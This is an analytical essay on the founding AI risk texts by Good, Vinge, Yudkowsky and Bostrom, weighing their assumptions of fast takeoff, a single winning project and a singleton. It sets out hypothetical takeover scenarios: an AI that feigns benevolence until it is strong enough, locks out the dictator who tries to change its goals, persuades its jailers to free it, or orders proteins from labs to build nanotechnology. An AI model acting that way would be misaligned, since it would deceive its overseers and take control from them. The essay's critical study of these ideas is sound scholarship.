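# Singleton and fast-takeoff assumptions in the founding texts of AI risk

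## The texts, the institutions and the terms

Between about 2000 and 2014, a small group of writers produced the first detailed literature on the possibility that artificial intelligence could end human control of the future. Most of them worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), or at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University. In their main scenario, somebody builds a single AI system that can improve its own design. The system quickly becomes far more capable than people and then pursues goals that nobody meant to give it.

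People who use AI maliciously are mostly missing from this scenario, which is odd, since people have turned most powerful technologies against each other. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, his history of the group he worked in, Anders Sandberg (2024) wrote that its research on AI dealt mainly with risk from the systems themselves, without human malice. The exception he named was a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. This literature may have centred on one runaway system, and not on people using AI against each other, because the writers assumed very fast progress and a single winner. On those assumptions, the intentions of the people involved hardly matter. Testing this explanation requires some history and then some definitions, because "fast takeoff" is used for several different claims.

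### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, published the central idea in 1965, before either institute existed. At the time he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

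Those steps don't determine how long the explosion lasts, how many machines take part or who owns them. Good did not present the explosion mainly as a threat. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. Good guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. In his most famous line, he wrote that this machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition when they quote the line.

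Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, kept Good's condition but thought Good had passed over the disturbing part. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the change to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. He thought governments could not stop it, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage, so a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also thought that confining the machine would fail, and asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly. The prisoners would have a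 year to think for every half-minute of the jailers' time, and would sooner or later find some "helpful advice" that would get them released.

In 1993, Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence rather than assuming a single AI project: computers alone, large computer networks together with their users, people closely linked to machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He had hoped that amplifying human minds would be the safer path. One of his informal reviewers warned that this would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge accepted the point. He wrote that humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, and that a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than an enhanced human one.

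### The two institutes and their texts

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, according to the entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Yudkowsky became its main author. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and that the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion. The institute had also handed its work on teaching rationality to another organisation and now did only research.

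FHI came to AI more slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started it in 2005 with three years of funding from the Oxford Martin School. According to Sandberg, the early staff (three salaried researchers besides Bostrom) worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and circulated an early manuscript among the guests. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that its farewell statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

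The main texts, apart from Good's and Vinge's, are these:

- Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked how to build a self-improving AI that stays benevolent while it redesigns itself.
- Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, revised his account of what such an AI should be trying to do.
- Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a world order with one decision-maker at the top, and weighed its advantages and dangers.
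- *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, put AI beside other threats to civilisation.
- Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, sketched the assumptions behind an explosion and the evidence for them.
- Muehlhauser and Helm, in a 2012 book chapter on machine ethics, began from the prospect of a self-improving AI that people could not stop.
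- Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, argued over whether one AI could race ahead of everyone else.
- Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the case its fullest form.

The circle was small. Anna Salamon, who wrote the 2011 abstract with Bostrom, belonged to the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on catastrophic risk. FHI helped start the group blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and LessWrong, the forum where much of the later argument took place, grew out of it. Shared assumptions spread easily among people who read each other this closely. But the circle also included a critic, the economist Robin Hanson, who was an FHI research associate and Yudkowsky's opponent in the debate.

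### What the words mean

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The writers expected recursive self-improvement to drive it, with AI improving AI and each gain speeding up the next. The Singularity Institute used the term "seed AI" for the first program in such a chain, which people would build to improve its own design.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom defined takeoff speeds differently. In 2001, Yudkowsky contrasted a slow takeoff of months or years with a hard takeoff of weeks or hours. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Two writers who both expect a takeoff of eighteen months could therefore describe it differently, as slow on Yudkowsky's scale or moderate on Bostrom's.

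A discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability above the earlier trend, which is different from fast growth. If a measure of capability doubles every month, it reaches 4,096 times its starting value after a year, but there is no discontinuity, because anyone who knew the trend could have predicted the whole curve. If the measure instead grows by 5 percent a year and then jumps by 63 percent in a day, about ten years' worth of ordinary growth, that jump is a discontinuity even though progress is otherwise slow.

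A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on the period, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Readers looked for historical cases in the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), a post in Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book. Joshua Fox offered two, neither of which is a clear precedent for a single project that outgrows everyone else. The first was Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men, though others replied that the Spaniards were also helped by epidemics and large numbers of local allies. The second was the brief American monopoly on the atomic bomb. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had already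 survived the loss of much of its army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and Grace added that the United States was a large part of the world to begin with, so the case is weak evidence about what a small group could do.

Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain effectively, including taxation and territory. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code, if the code spread everywhere and its followers enforced it on one another. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

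A decisive strategic advantage need not lead to a singleton, because whoever has that capacity may decline to use it. A singleton is an arrangement, and it can also form without a conqueror if states hand over their powers by treaty. The outcome is multipolar if several AI systems or AI-using powers coexist and none dominates.

### Four claims that travel together

In these terms, the standard scenario contains four claims: progress is fast, it is sudden, it happens inside one project, and it ends in one ruler. Each can be true while the other three are false. Yudkowsky combined them in 2001 when he took as his default a single seed AI that rises very rapidly to nearly absolute physical power, at least potentially.

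A fast takeoff, a sudden jump in ability, a single project and a singleton can each occur without the other three. If twenty companies publish their methods and all their systems double in ability every month along the same smooth curve, progress is fast, but there is no jump, single project or singleton. If the takeoff instead lasts forty years, and midway through somebody publishes a trick that gives everybody ten years' worth of improvement overnight, there is a sudden jump in a slow and widely shared takeoff. Governments might agree to keep all advanced research in one international laboratory, which makes steady progress for decades while the governments funding it remain independent. That is a single project without speed, a jump or a singleton. Finally, the twenty companies could all stay in business and improve their products gradually for a century while the world's states merge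 into a federation, which would create a singleton without any AI project having won.

The claims support one another, which is probably why people run them together. If a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and the takeoff lasts three days, the project finishes before the rival starts. If the takeoff lasts five years, the rival stays six months behind but has plenty of time to copy, steal or form alliances. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who commented in Grace's reading group, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could well give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Others think the link is looser. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, is on the reading list in the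 EA Forum's entry. On that view, evidence against a fast takeoff doesn't settle whether there will be one winner.

In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) asked separately whether a soft takeoff would produce a global hegemon and whether that hegemon would be malevolent or benevolent. One might also ask whether the hegemon would be a machine or a person using one.

### Three dangers and their blurred borders

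In a misaligned takeover, an AI system seizes control in pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. An early example appears in *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky has an imaginary sceptic describe an AI whose makers ask it to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity as a side effect.

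Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause large-scale harm, by people whose system works as they intend. For example, a sect misuses AI if it uses an AI system to design a pathogen and then releases the pathogen.

In power concentration, a person or small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. For example, a president could replace soldiers, police and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally and then cancel the elections, because nobody would be left whose refusal could stop him. Bostrom described the general form of this danger in 2005, in which a state, an elite or an individual gets a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or to take enormous resources. Superintelligence was one of his examples of such an advantage.

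Real events might not fit a single definition. Kokotajlo gave an example in a later comment under Grace's post, in reply to the point that the Spaniards had local help. He wrote that an AI would have local help too. Its takeover might look like a third world war between human factions, with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them. It would become clear who was in charge only after the conflict ended, and until then observers would have called it misuse.

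The order can also be reversed. Suppose a dictator takes over a country using an AI that runs his army and his surveillance. The AI obeys him for ten years and starves a rebellious province on his orders. Then he tries to change its goals, and it locks him out. The story begins as power concentration, includes misuse and ends as a misaligned takeover. The last step is easy because the dictator has already disarmed everyone who might have resisted. Someone who classified the catastrophe by its final event would attribute it to misalignment and leave out the coup.

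## The Singularity Institute's case for one self-improving AI

In the Singularity Institute's main scenario, an AI surpasses its owner within weeks or hours of starting to improve itself, so a dictator would not get ten years of obedience from it. His intentions would affect the outcome only through the goals he had managed to give the program beforehand.

Put together from texts that the Institute's authors wrote between 2001 and 2013, the argument goes roughly like this:

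1. Somebody writes a seed AI.
2. The program finds enough improvements to keep recursive self-improvement going.
3. The process runs at the speed of computers, so the program goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or less.
4. The program uses its intelligence to develop technology that people don't have, above all molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule.
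5. It gets there before anyone else has a comparable system, which gives it nearly absolute physical power, at least potentially.
6. What happens to humanity then depends on the program's goals.

Singularity Institute writers argued for some of these steps, adopted others because a careful engineer plans for the worst, and explained others through analogies with physics and biology. Readers can easily mistake the worst-case assumptions for forecasts, especially the assumptions about speed.

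### Planning for the worst case

Yudkowsky, who called an AI "Friendly" if it helps people and doesn't harm them, pointed out in *Creating Friendly AI* that "conservative" means opposite things to forecasters and engineers. A conservative forecast of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer designs the bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky told AI designers to think like the engineer. Goals that keep an AI safe when it has advanced nanotechnology will probably also keep it safe when it runs a city's traffic lights, but goals that are safe for running traffic lights may not be safe for an AI with nanotechnology.

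His table of assumptions puts the two kinds of caution side by side. In shortened form:

| | Cautious forecast | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI improves | Slowly, with human help or real-world experience | Rapidly and on its own |
| What it needs to begin | Nearly human intelligence | No general intelligence at all |
| Length of the takeoff | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| How far its mind changes | A little | Drastically |
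| Its place in the world | It must cooperate with people to survive | It has its own nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| If something goes wrong | Someone pulls the plug | There is no second try |

The last row means that the designers can't afford a single error that they are unable to undo.

Yudkowsky supported this by comparing the stakes. A faulty traffic-control AI endangers a few million drivers and pedestrians, while an AI far beyond human ability endangers everyone, which in 2001 meant about six billion people. Since a thousandth of six billion is six million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the second AI should count about as much as the certainty of the first. He said he was not a strict believer in this kind of calculation, but he thought it made the valid point that people should consider the stakes as well as the odds when choosing what to prepare for.

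This is good advice, but it isn't evidence that a takeoff lasts hours. An engineer can design a bridge for ten times the expected traffic without believing that much will come. Yudkowsky also admitted that a designer using this method can always add worst cases until the problem becomes impossible. For example, if the first system to take off is stupid enough, he was not sure that any training could give it lasting goals.

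But Yudkowsky also predicted a fast takeoff. He wrote that he pictured an extremely powerful AI after an "ultrarapid takeoff" partly because he thought this "actually the most likely scenario". So he had two reasons for assuming speed, and evidence about the world could count only against the prediction. In *Creating Friendly AI* he defended the prediction only briefly, appealing to the dynamics of self-improvement and referring readers to a longer text on seed AI.

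The two reasons appear together again in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He assumed that an AI might make arbitrarily large jumps in intelligence because this was the conservative assumption and because such jumps seemed probable to him. He added that the assumption discourages people from building AI they don't understand, which is a reason to tell people to expect jumps but has no bearing on whether they will happen. He also accepted that wherever slow progress would be more dangerous, the conservative assumption is slow progress, so a safety plan should survive an AI that stays near human level for years.

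### The nuclear pile

When Yudkowsky announced the chapter's draft, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it. The chapter's best-known passage answers the common objection that AI research had been slow for fifty years, so its results would be slow too. Yudkowsky replied that this confuses the speed of research with the speed of the thing being studied. Physicists needed years to build the first nuclear reactor, but once they had it, events inside it happened on the timescale of nuclear reactions.

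The reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation is called *k*. If the pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and *k* is 0.9994, about 500 are left after 1,155 generations. If *k* is 1.0006, there are about 2,000. A difference of about a tenth of one percent in *k* therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing.

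The approach to this threshold looks undramatic. Suppose one stray neutron enters the pile in every generation. The total levels off at 10 when *k* is 0.9, at 100 when *k* is 0.99, and at 1,000 when *k* is 0.999. When *k* reaches 1, the total keeps climbing. Someone who watched only the total and knew nothing about neutrons would have seen it level off every time before, and might have expected it to do so again.

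Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in an atomic pile, on 2 December 1942. Enrico Fermi, the physicist in charge, had calculated that the pile could sustain a reaction once it had between 56 and 57 layers, so his team inserted rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, before adding the 57th. They then pulled out a rod six inches at a time, and each time the neutron level rose and flattened out. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would not flatten out. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after fourteen doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000.

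Fermi knew that about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come late, from fission products that take a while to break down, and this delay gave him those 28 minutes. The pile's *k* was 1.0006 with the late neutrons and only 0.9946 without them, so the reaction could grow no faster than they arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same fourteen doublings would then have taken 1.4 seconds, too little time for anyone to put the rod back in.

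In the analogy, a neutron stands for an improvement to the program, and *k* for the average number of further improvements that each one makes possible. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement by the programmers sets off a chain of about 1,667 improvements in all, and then the program needs their help again. If *k* is 1.0006, it can keep improving without them. Programmers who make steady progress might therefore spend years on systems that improve themselves a little and stop, and then build one that keeps going. Improvements that depend on new chip factories are like the late neutrons, because waiting for them slows the AI's growth. An AI that can rewrite its own software or rent more servers can start on the next improvement at once.

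The pile shows that smooth causes can have sudden effects, which is enough to answer someone who thinks that slow research guarantees a slow takeoff, but it can't show that AI has such a threshold. Uranium atoms are all alike, and the reaction used up almost none of them in half an hour, so *k* held steady. Improvements to a program differ from each other, and the program presumably finds the easy ones first, so its *k* may well fall as it improves, perhaps back below 1. In 2013 Yudkowsky added a footnote saying that he intended no argument by analogy and only wanted a simple process to start from. He mentioned one difference that makes AI look worse than uranium, which is that a program with goals of its own might resist attempts to control it, while the pile could not resist the cadmium rod.

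### Would the improvements keep coming?

The value of *k* for AI depends on what Yudkowsky called returns on cognitive reinvestment, which are how much intelligence a program gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he described three possible worlds.

In the first, which he called the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so the return on an amount of work *w* might grow only as log(*w*). Using base-ten logarithms, a program that put a million units of work into improving itself would get back 6 units. If it added these 6 to the million and tried again, it would get back about 6.000003. In this scenario, engineers could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve only a little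 more than one copy and might not be worth the electricity needed to run them.

In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI systems do a growing share of the work, and growth speeds up until the economy doubles in between a month and a year. No single AI matters much compared with more than seven billion people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

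Yudkowsky defended the "intelligence explosion", in which *k* is well above 1 even without the slow steps. He and others also called this a hard takeoff, or "FOOM". He argued, among other things, that farming, science and computers had made humanity much more productive, but nobody could use the gains to enlarge a brain or speed up its neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, he reasoned, so its growth should be much steeper than anything in the economic record.

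Some critics answered that this loop already existed, because the engineers who design computer chips use computers. In the 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked how much chip design at Intel would slow down if its engineers had to use computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they got computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed but learn nothing from the design. He didn't know, as he didn't work at Intel. The loop is strong only if the pace of chip design closely follows the speed of the engineers' computers. If the pace hardly changes, progress still depends mostly on human brains, which don't get any faster.

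Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on the returns. Researchers with unchanging brains might produce technology that grows exponentially with time, y = eᵗ. If the speed of progress instead depends in the same way on the level the technology has already reached, then dy/dt = eʸ. Starting from zero, the solution is y = −ln(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1. No physical process can reach infinity, but the equation is an idealized model of an explosion. If the returns follow a square root instead, dy/dt = √y, then y grows only with the square of time and eventually falls behind an ordinary, exponentially growing economy.

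So the case for an explosion needs a reason to think returns are high. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that the pace of self-improvement depends on two conflicting pressures: each improvement helps an AI find more, but the easiest ones are found first. They thought the pace would probably be fast and gave three reasons.

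The first two belong together. They reported that most people in the field considered software, not hardware, the bottleneck for powerful AI, and they expected hardware to keep improving quickly. When somebody writes the right software, there may be a surplus of computers on which to run many copies at high speed. If computing per dollar doubles every eighteen months, and programmers find the software ten years after the hardware could first have run it, a budget that would once have paid for one copy now pays for about a hundred. This argument has force, but it depends on the hardware being ready before the software. If the software comes early and hardware is the bottleneck, the first system will need all the computers its makers can afford, leaving no surplus to expand into.

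The third reason is that nothing has optimised humans for intelligence. We are the first species able to produce a technological civilisation, and "possibly dumbest" of all those that could. A web version of the paper, MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a slower and smaller community of human researchers would have created the AI, so some fairly easy improvements are probably left for it to find. There does seem to be a lot of room above human intelligence, but that doesn't establish how quickly anyone can reach those higher levels. The paper cautiously concludes that the first AI with humanlike research ability "might be able to" reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures. A five-year takeoff would fit that conclusion if the safety measures took ten years to develop.

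In 2013 Yudkowsky also drew on human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, it should have needed far longer. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified, and the growth of the brain is hard to interpret. In *New report*, he suggested that bigger brains are evidence that extra brain tissue had become more worthwhile, presumably because its wiring had improved, and so don't directly show how much intelligence a given amount of extra brain adds. The argument counts against the fizzle, but it measures how hard the problem was for natural selection, and different things may be easy for a program that edits its own code.

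In chess, whether the returns to computing power diminish depends on how playing strength is measured. Yudkowsky noted that exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in its Elo rating, the standard measure of strength, which looks like the fizzle. The Elo scale is logarithmic, however, and every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten. Measured by odds, each doubling of computing power multiplies the program's advantage by about the same factor, so the returns don't diminish. Determining whether intelligence has diminishing returns therefore requires choosing a unit of intelligence, and there isn't an agreed one.

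Yudkowsky presented his report as the statement of an open problem, not a solution. He asked only how fast an agent could improve if it tried as hard as possible and met no obstacles beyond those already in the world. He left out government monitoring because he had seen too many circular discussions in which someone says that monitoring will prevent an intelligence explosion and then, when challenged, says that an explosion is impossible anyway. This is a sensible way to study one variable, but it gives only a maximum speed. A forecast would also have to account for governments, companies and the conflicts among them.

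### From intelligence to physical power

Yudkowsky argued that intelligence could make an AI powerful even if it started out as software on somebody's computers. A sceptic might say that intelligence is no match for a gun, but Yudkowsky replied that this sounds sensible only to people who think of intelligence as what separates a professor from a businessman. On the scale from amoeba to human, the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein is a small dot. Human intelligence produced guns and money, and it let people without impressive claws or teeth beat lions and wolves by inventing new ways to fight. He also counted persuading people, predicting them and making long-term plans as intelligence, so a superintelligent AI would be much more than a very good mathematician.

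This argument has some force, since intelligence is the source of human power. But it is an analogy between species, and it is weak evidence about timing. People needed many thousands of years to get from spears to tanks, and millions of them worked on it and passed on what they knew. An AI could start with all that knowledge, but it would still have to build things, and the Institute's timetable of weeks or hours leaves little time for failed experiments.

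Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario suggests how an AI might keep improving itself. The AI first rewrites its software and buys or steals computing power. When these gains run out, it is clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to make tiny molecular factories, which then make better ones. Soon it has nanotechnology and can build much faster processors. Yudkowsky warned that any such story adds many assumptions. His argument needed only one route to work, and a superintelligence might find a better one than he could, but this doesn't establish how long that route would take.

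The role of independent nanotechnology also changed in the course of *Creating Friendly AI*. In the table, it is an assumption that designers should make to be on the safe side. A few pages later, it is part of Yudkowsky's default scenario, in which the seed AI develops extremely advanced technology as fast as the physical world allows. He then called the AI's potential for absolute power unavoidable and a direct consequence of how fast self-improvement can go. That follows if the AI can turn thought into machinery almost at once, which is the same assumption that the table included as a precaution.

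Yudkowsky thought an AI might hold absolute physical power and never use it in a way people would mind. He described one benign version, the Sysop Scenario, in which the AI acts as a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space. The outcome would then depend on the AI's goals. In the 2006 draft he mocked people who ignore those goals with the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes.

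The Institute expected the worst from an AI with carelessly chosen goals because such an AI would be indifferent to people. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed a robot rebellion as science fiction. People need scarce resources to survive, and an AI with almost any goal could find another use for them. It might also pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to keep its makers from destroying it. Yudkowsky later divided this argument into separate theses: that an intelligent agent can have almost any goal, that human values are too complicated to sum up in a simple instruction, and that most goals make it useful to acquire matter and energy. None of these theses involves a takeoff. They would be just as true of an AI that took thirty years to become powerful, though people would then have more chances to notice and correct a mistake.

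### Why only one?

The Institute gave much less argument for a single winner than for speed. It also could not defend the assumption of a single winner as a safety margin, because Yudkowsky listed a "monolithic, singleton AI" among the non-conservative assumptions in a second table in *Creating Friendly AI*. (He meant one mind, not the kind of world order that Bostrom later called a singleton.) The conservative assumption in the table is that there are many AIs with different goals, possibly with a society of their own or even evolution. A designer should also not trust the majority to keep order among them, and should assume that one unfriendly AI, "possibly among millions", can severely damage humanity.

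By his own rule, then, a designer should prepare for a world full of AIs, although Yudkowsky's default scenario has just one. The two are consistent because the table lists what a good design should survive, while the default scenario is what he expected to happen. Someone who doubts his forecast can still plan for a fast takeoff out of caution. But caution gives no reason to plan for a single AI, because Yudkowsky thought that a diverse and evolving population would make Friendliness substantially more difficult.

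The Singularity Institute expected a single AI to prevail because it expected a fast takeoff. If takeoff lasts days, even a small lead is enough. For example, if two projects are a week apart and both double their AI's ability every day, the leading AI is always 128 times as capable as the other. It could also use its advantage to stop the other AI, making its lead permanent. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect. He later wrote that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could end up "mostly determining the final outcomes" for intelligent life from Earth.

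MIRI compared the arrival of self-improving AI with the origin of life. The first molecule that could copy itself was crude, but it mattered enormously because it was first. The comparison supports the idea that an early AI might have lasting effects. It is a poor model of a single winner, though, because the molecule's descendants became millions of species that still compete with one another.

The first-mover effect was also the basis of the Institute's plan. In the chapter, Yudkowsky sorted ways of reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a few people defect. For example, a plan that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI fails if a single laboratory builds one. He considered such plans unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as the voters of a country or the members of the United Nations. This can work, but it takes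 a political movement and usually decades. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to do a particular job.

Friendly AI looked like a local strategy, provided that the first AI could prevent later ones from doing harm, because one careful team could then protect everyone without having to persuade the rest of the world. Without this first-mover effect, the team would produce one well-behaved AI among many, and the safety of the rest would depend on laws, treaties and other people's engineers. Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that a treaty to restrict AI would hold, because the benefits and competitive advantages of AI were too large. They also worried about an arms race "won by the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". As a small non-profit with a few researchers, the Institute had an obvious reason to hope that a local strategy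 was available. That doesn't make its forecast of a dominant first AI wrong, but the same forecast described the danger and made the Institute's solution feasible.

The theory of returns on reinvestment doesn't establish whether there will be one self-improving AI or many. Yudkowsky asked whether *k* could exceed 1 for "an AI trying to self-improve, or a global population of AIs", and he used the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups. Fermi's pile already contained everything it needed for its chain reaction. A self-improving AI would be similarly self-contained only if it could produce most of its next improvement by itself, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in their debate about whether it could. If it has to buy chips, tools and ideas from the rest of the economy, its suppliers and rivals will grow along with it.

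## Bostrom's case for a single dominant project

Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which an AI system improves mainly through its own work, rather than the work of its programmers, its suppliers and the rest of the world. A project whose system had passed that point could in principle leave everyone else behind. Chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* is about how quickly an AI of human ability would pass the crossover and how fast it would improve from there. Chapter 5 is about whether the first project to pass it could end up ruling the world. The Singularity Institute had mostly inferred a single winner from its assumption that AI would improve quickly. Bostrom treated the speed of improvement and the number of winners as separate questions, and he said when there might be several winners.

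Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, reported Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies, every 909 years in farming societies, and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another change of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. Bostrom found this history suggestive but didn't rest his case on it. Two earlier changes are very little to extrapolate from, and he wrote that the case for a machine intelligence revolution need not rely on fitting curves to the past. He wanted an account of what would make an AI improve quickly.

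### Effort and resistance

His account starts from a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to improve the system by a given amount. If effort doubles while recalcitrance halves, the system improves four times as fast. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, another post from her reading group, noted that the formula is true by definition. It therefore can't be used to predict anything until somebody explains how effort and recalcitrance will change.

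Bostrom thought recalcitrance was high or rising for most ways of increasing intelligence. Better diet and public health make people cleverer, for example, but the returns diminish steeply. Companies and governments put enormous effort into organising themselves better, and the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. AI might be different, and he gave several reasons:

- Programmers might have everything they need except one key insight. When somebody finds it, the AI could go from below human level to far above it.
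- An AI might have two ways of solving problems and use whichever works better. If the weaker one is improving quickly, nobody sees any benefit until it overtakes the other, and then the whole system starts improving at the faster rate.
- People may overlook progress in systems that still seem stupid to them, because they exaggerate the distance between a dull person and a brilliant one.
- An AI that learned to read well could absorb the internet in a short time.
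- Its owners could buy many times more hardware.

Effort would probably increase as well, because an AI near human level would attract money and researchers. After the crossover, recursive self-improvement would increase it further.

Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that a slow one "cannot be excluded". Brundage noted this caveat in his review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, and also quoted Bostrom's expectation that the book contained many mistakes. Because a moderate takeoff can last years, Bostrom's forecast covers an AI that gets from human level to superintelligence in an afternoon and one that takes three years.

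### Doubts about the speed

Grace rewrote the chapter's argument as ten numbered steps and found one especially doubtful. That step requires that, when AI reaches human level, effort is so high relative to recalcitrance that growth is already explosive or the crossover is close. She didn't think Bostrom had shown this.

Grace used Google to show how far a project can be from the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend half a percent of their time on searches. The improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Google would need almost 1,400 such improvements to double its pace. If its products also cooked for the staff, drove their cars and organised their thoughts, a 10 percent improvement in everything might make them nearly 10 percent more productive, and Google would have reached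 the crossover. Grace still found this hard to imagine. Until a project reaches the crossover, most of its progress comes from the rest of the world. In a comment on chapter 5, she said this suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed.

Grace also checked whether extra money speeds up a technology, as Bostrom expected it to for AI. She chose renewable energy before knowing what she would find. Rich countries' funding for this research rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis. Her measures of progress showed surprisingly little relationship with funding, and some were almost straight lines. This is a single case, and research can take years to produce results, but the finding counts a little against the assumption that attention alone would make AI progress much faster.

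One participant in the discussion said the chapter was too qualitative, because effort on many technologies increases without any of them growing to rival the whole world. To show that AI is unusual, Bostrom would have needed to estimate how much the effort would grow and how far away the crossover was, and he estimated neither.

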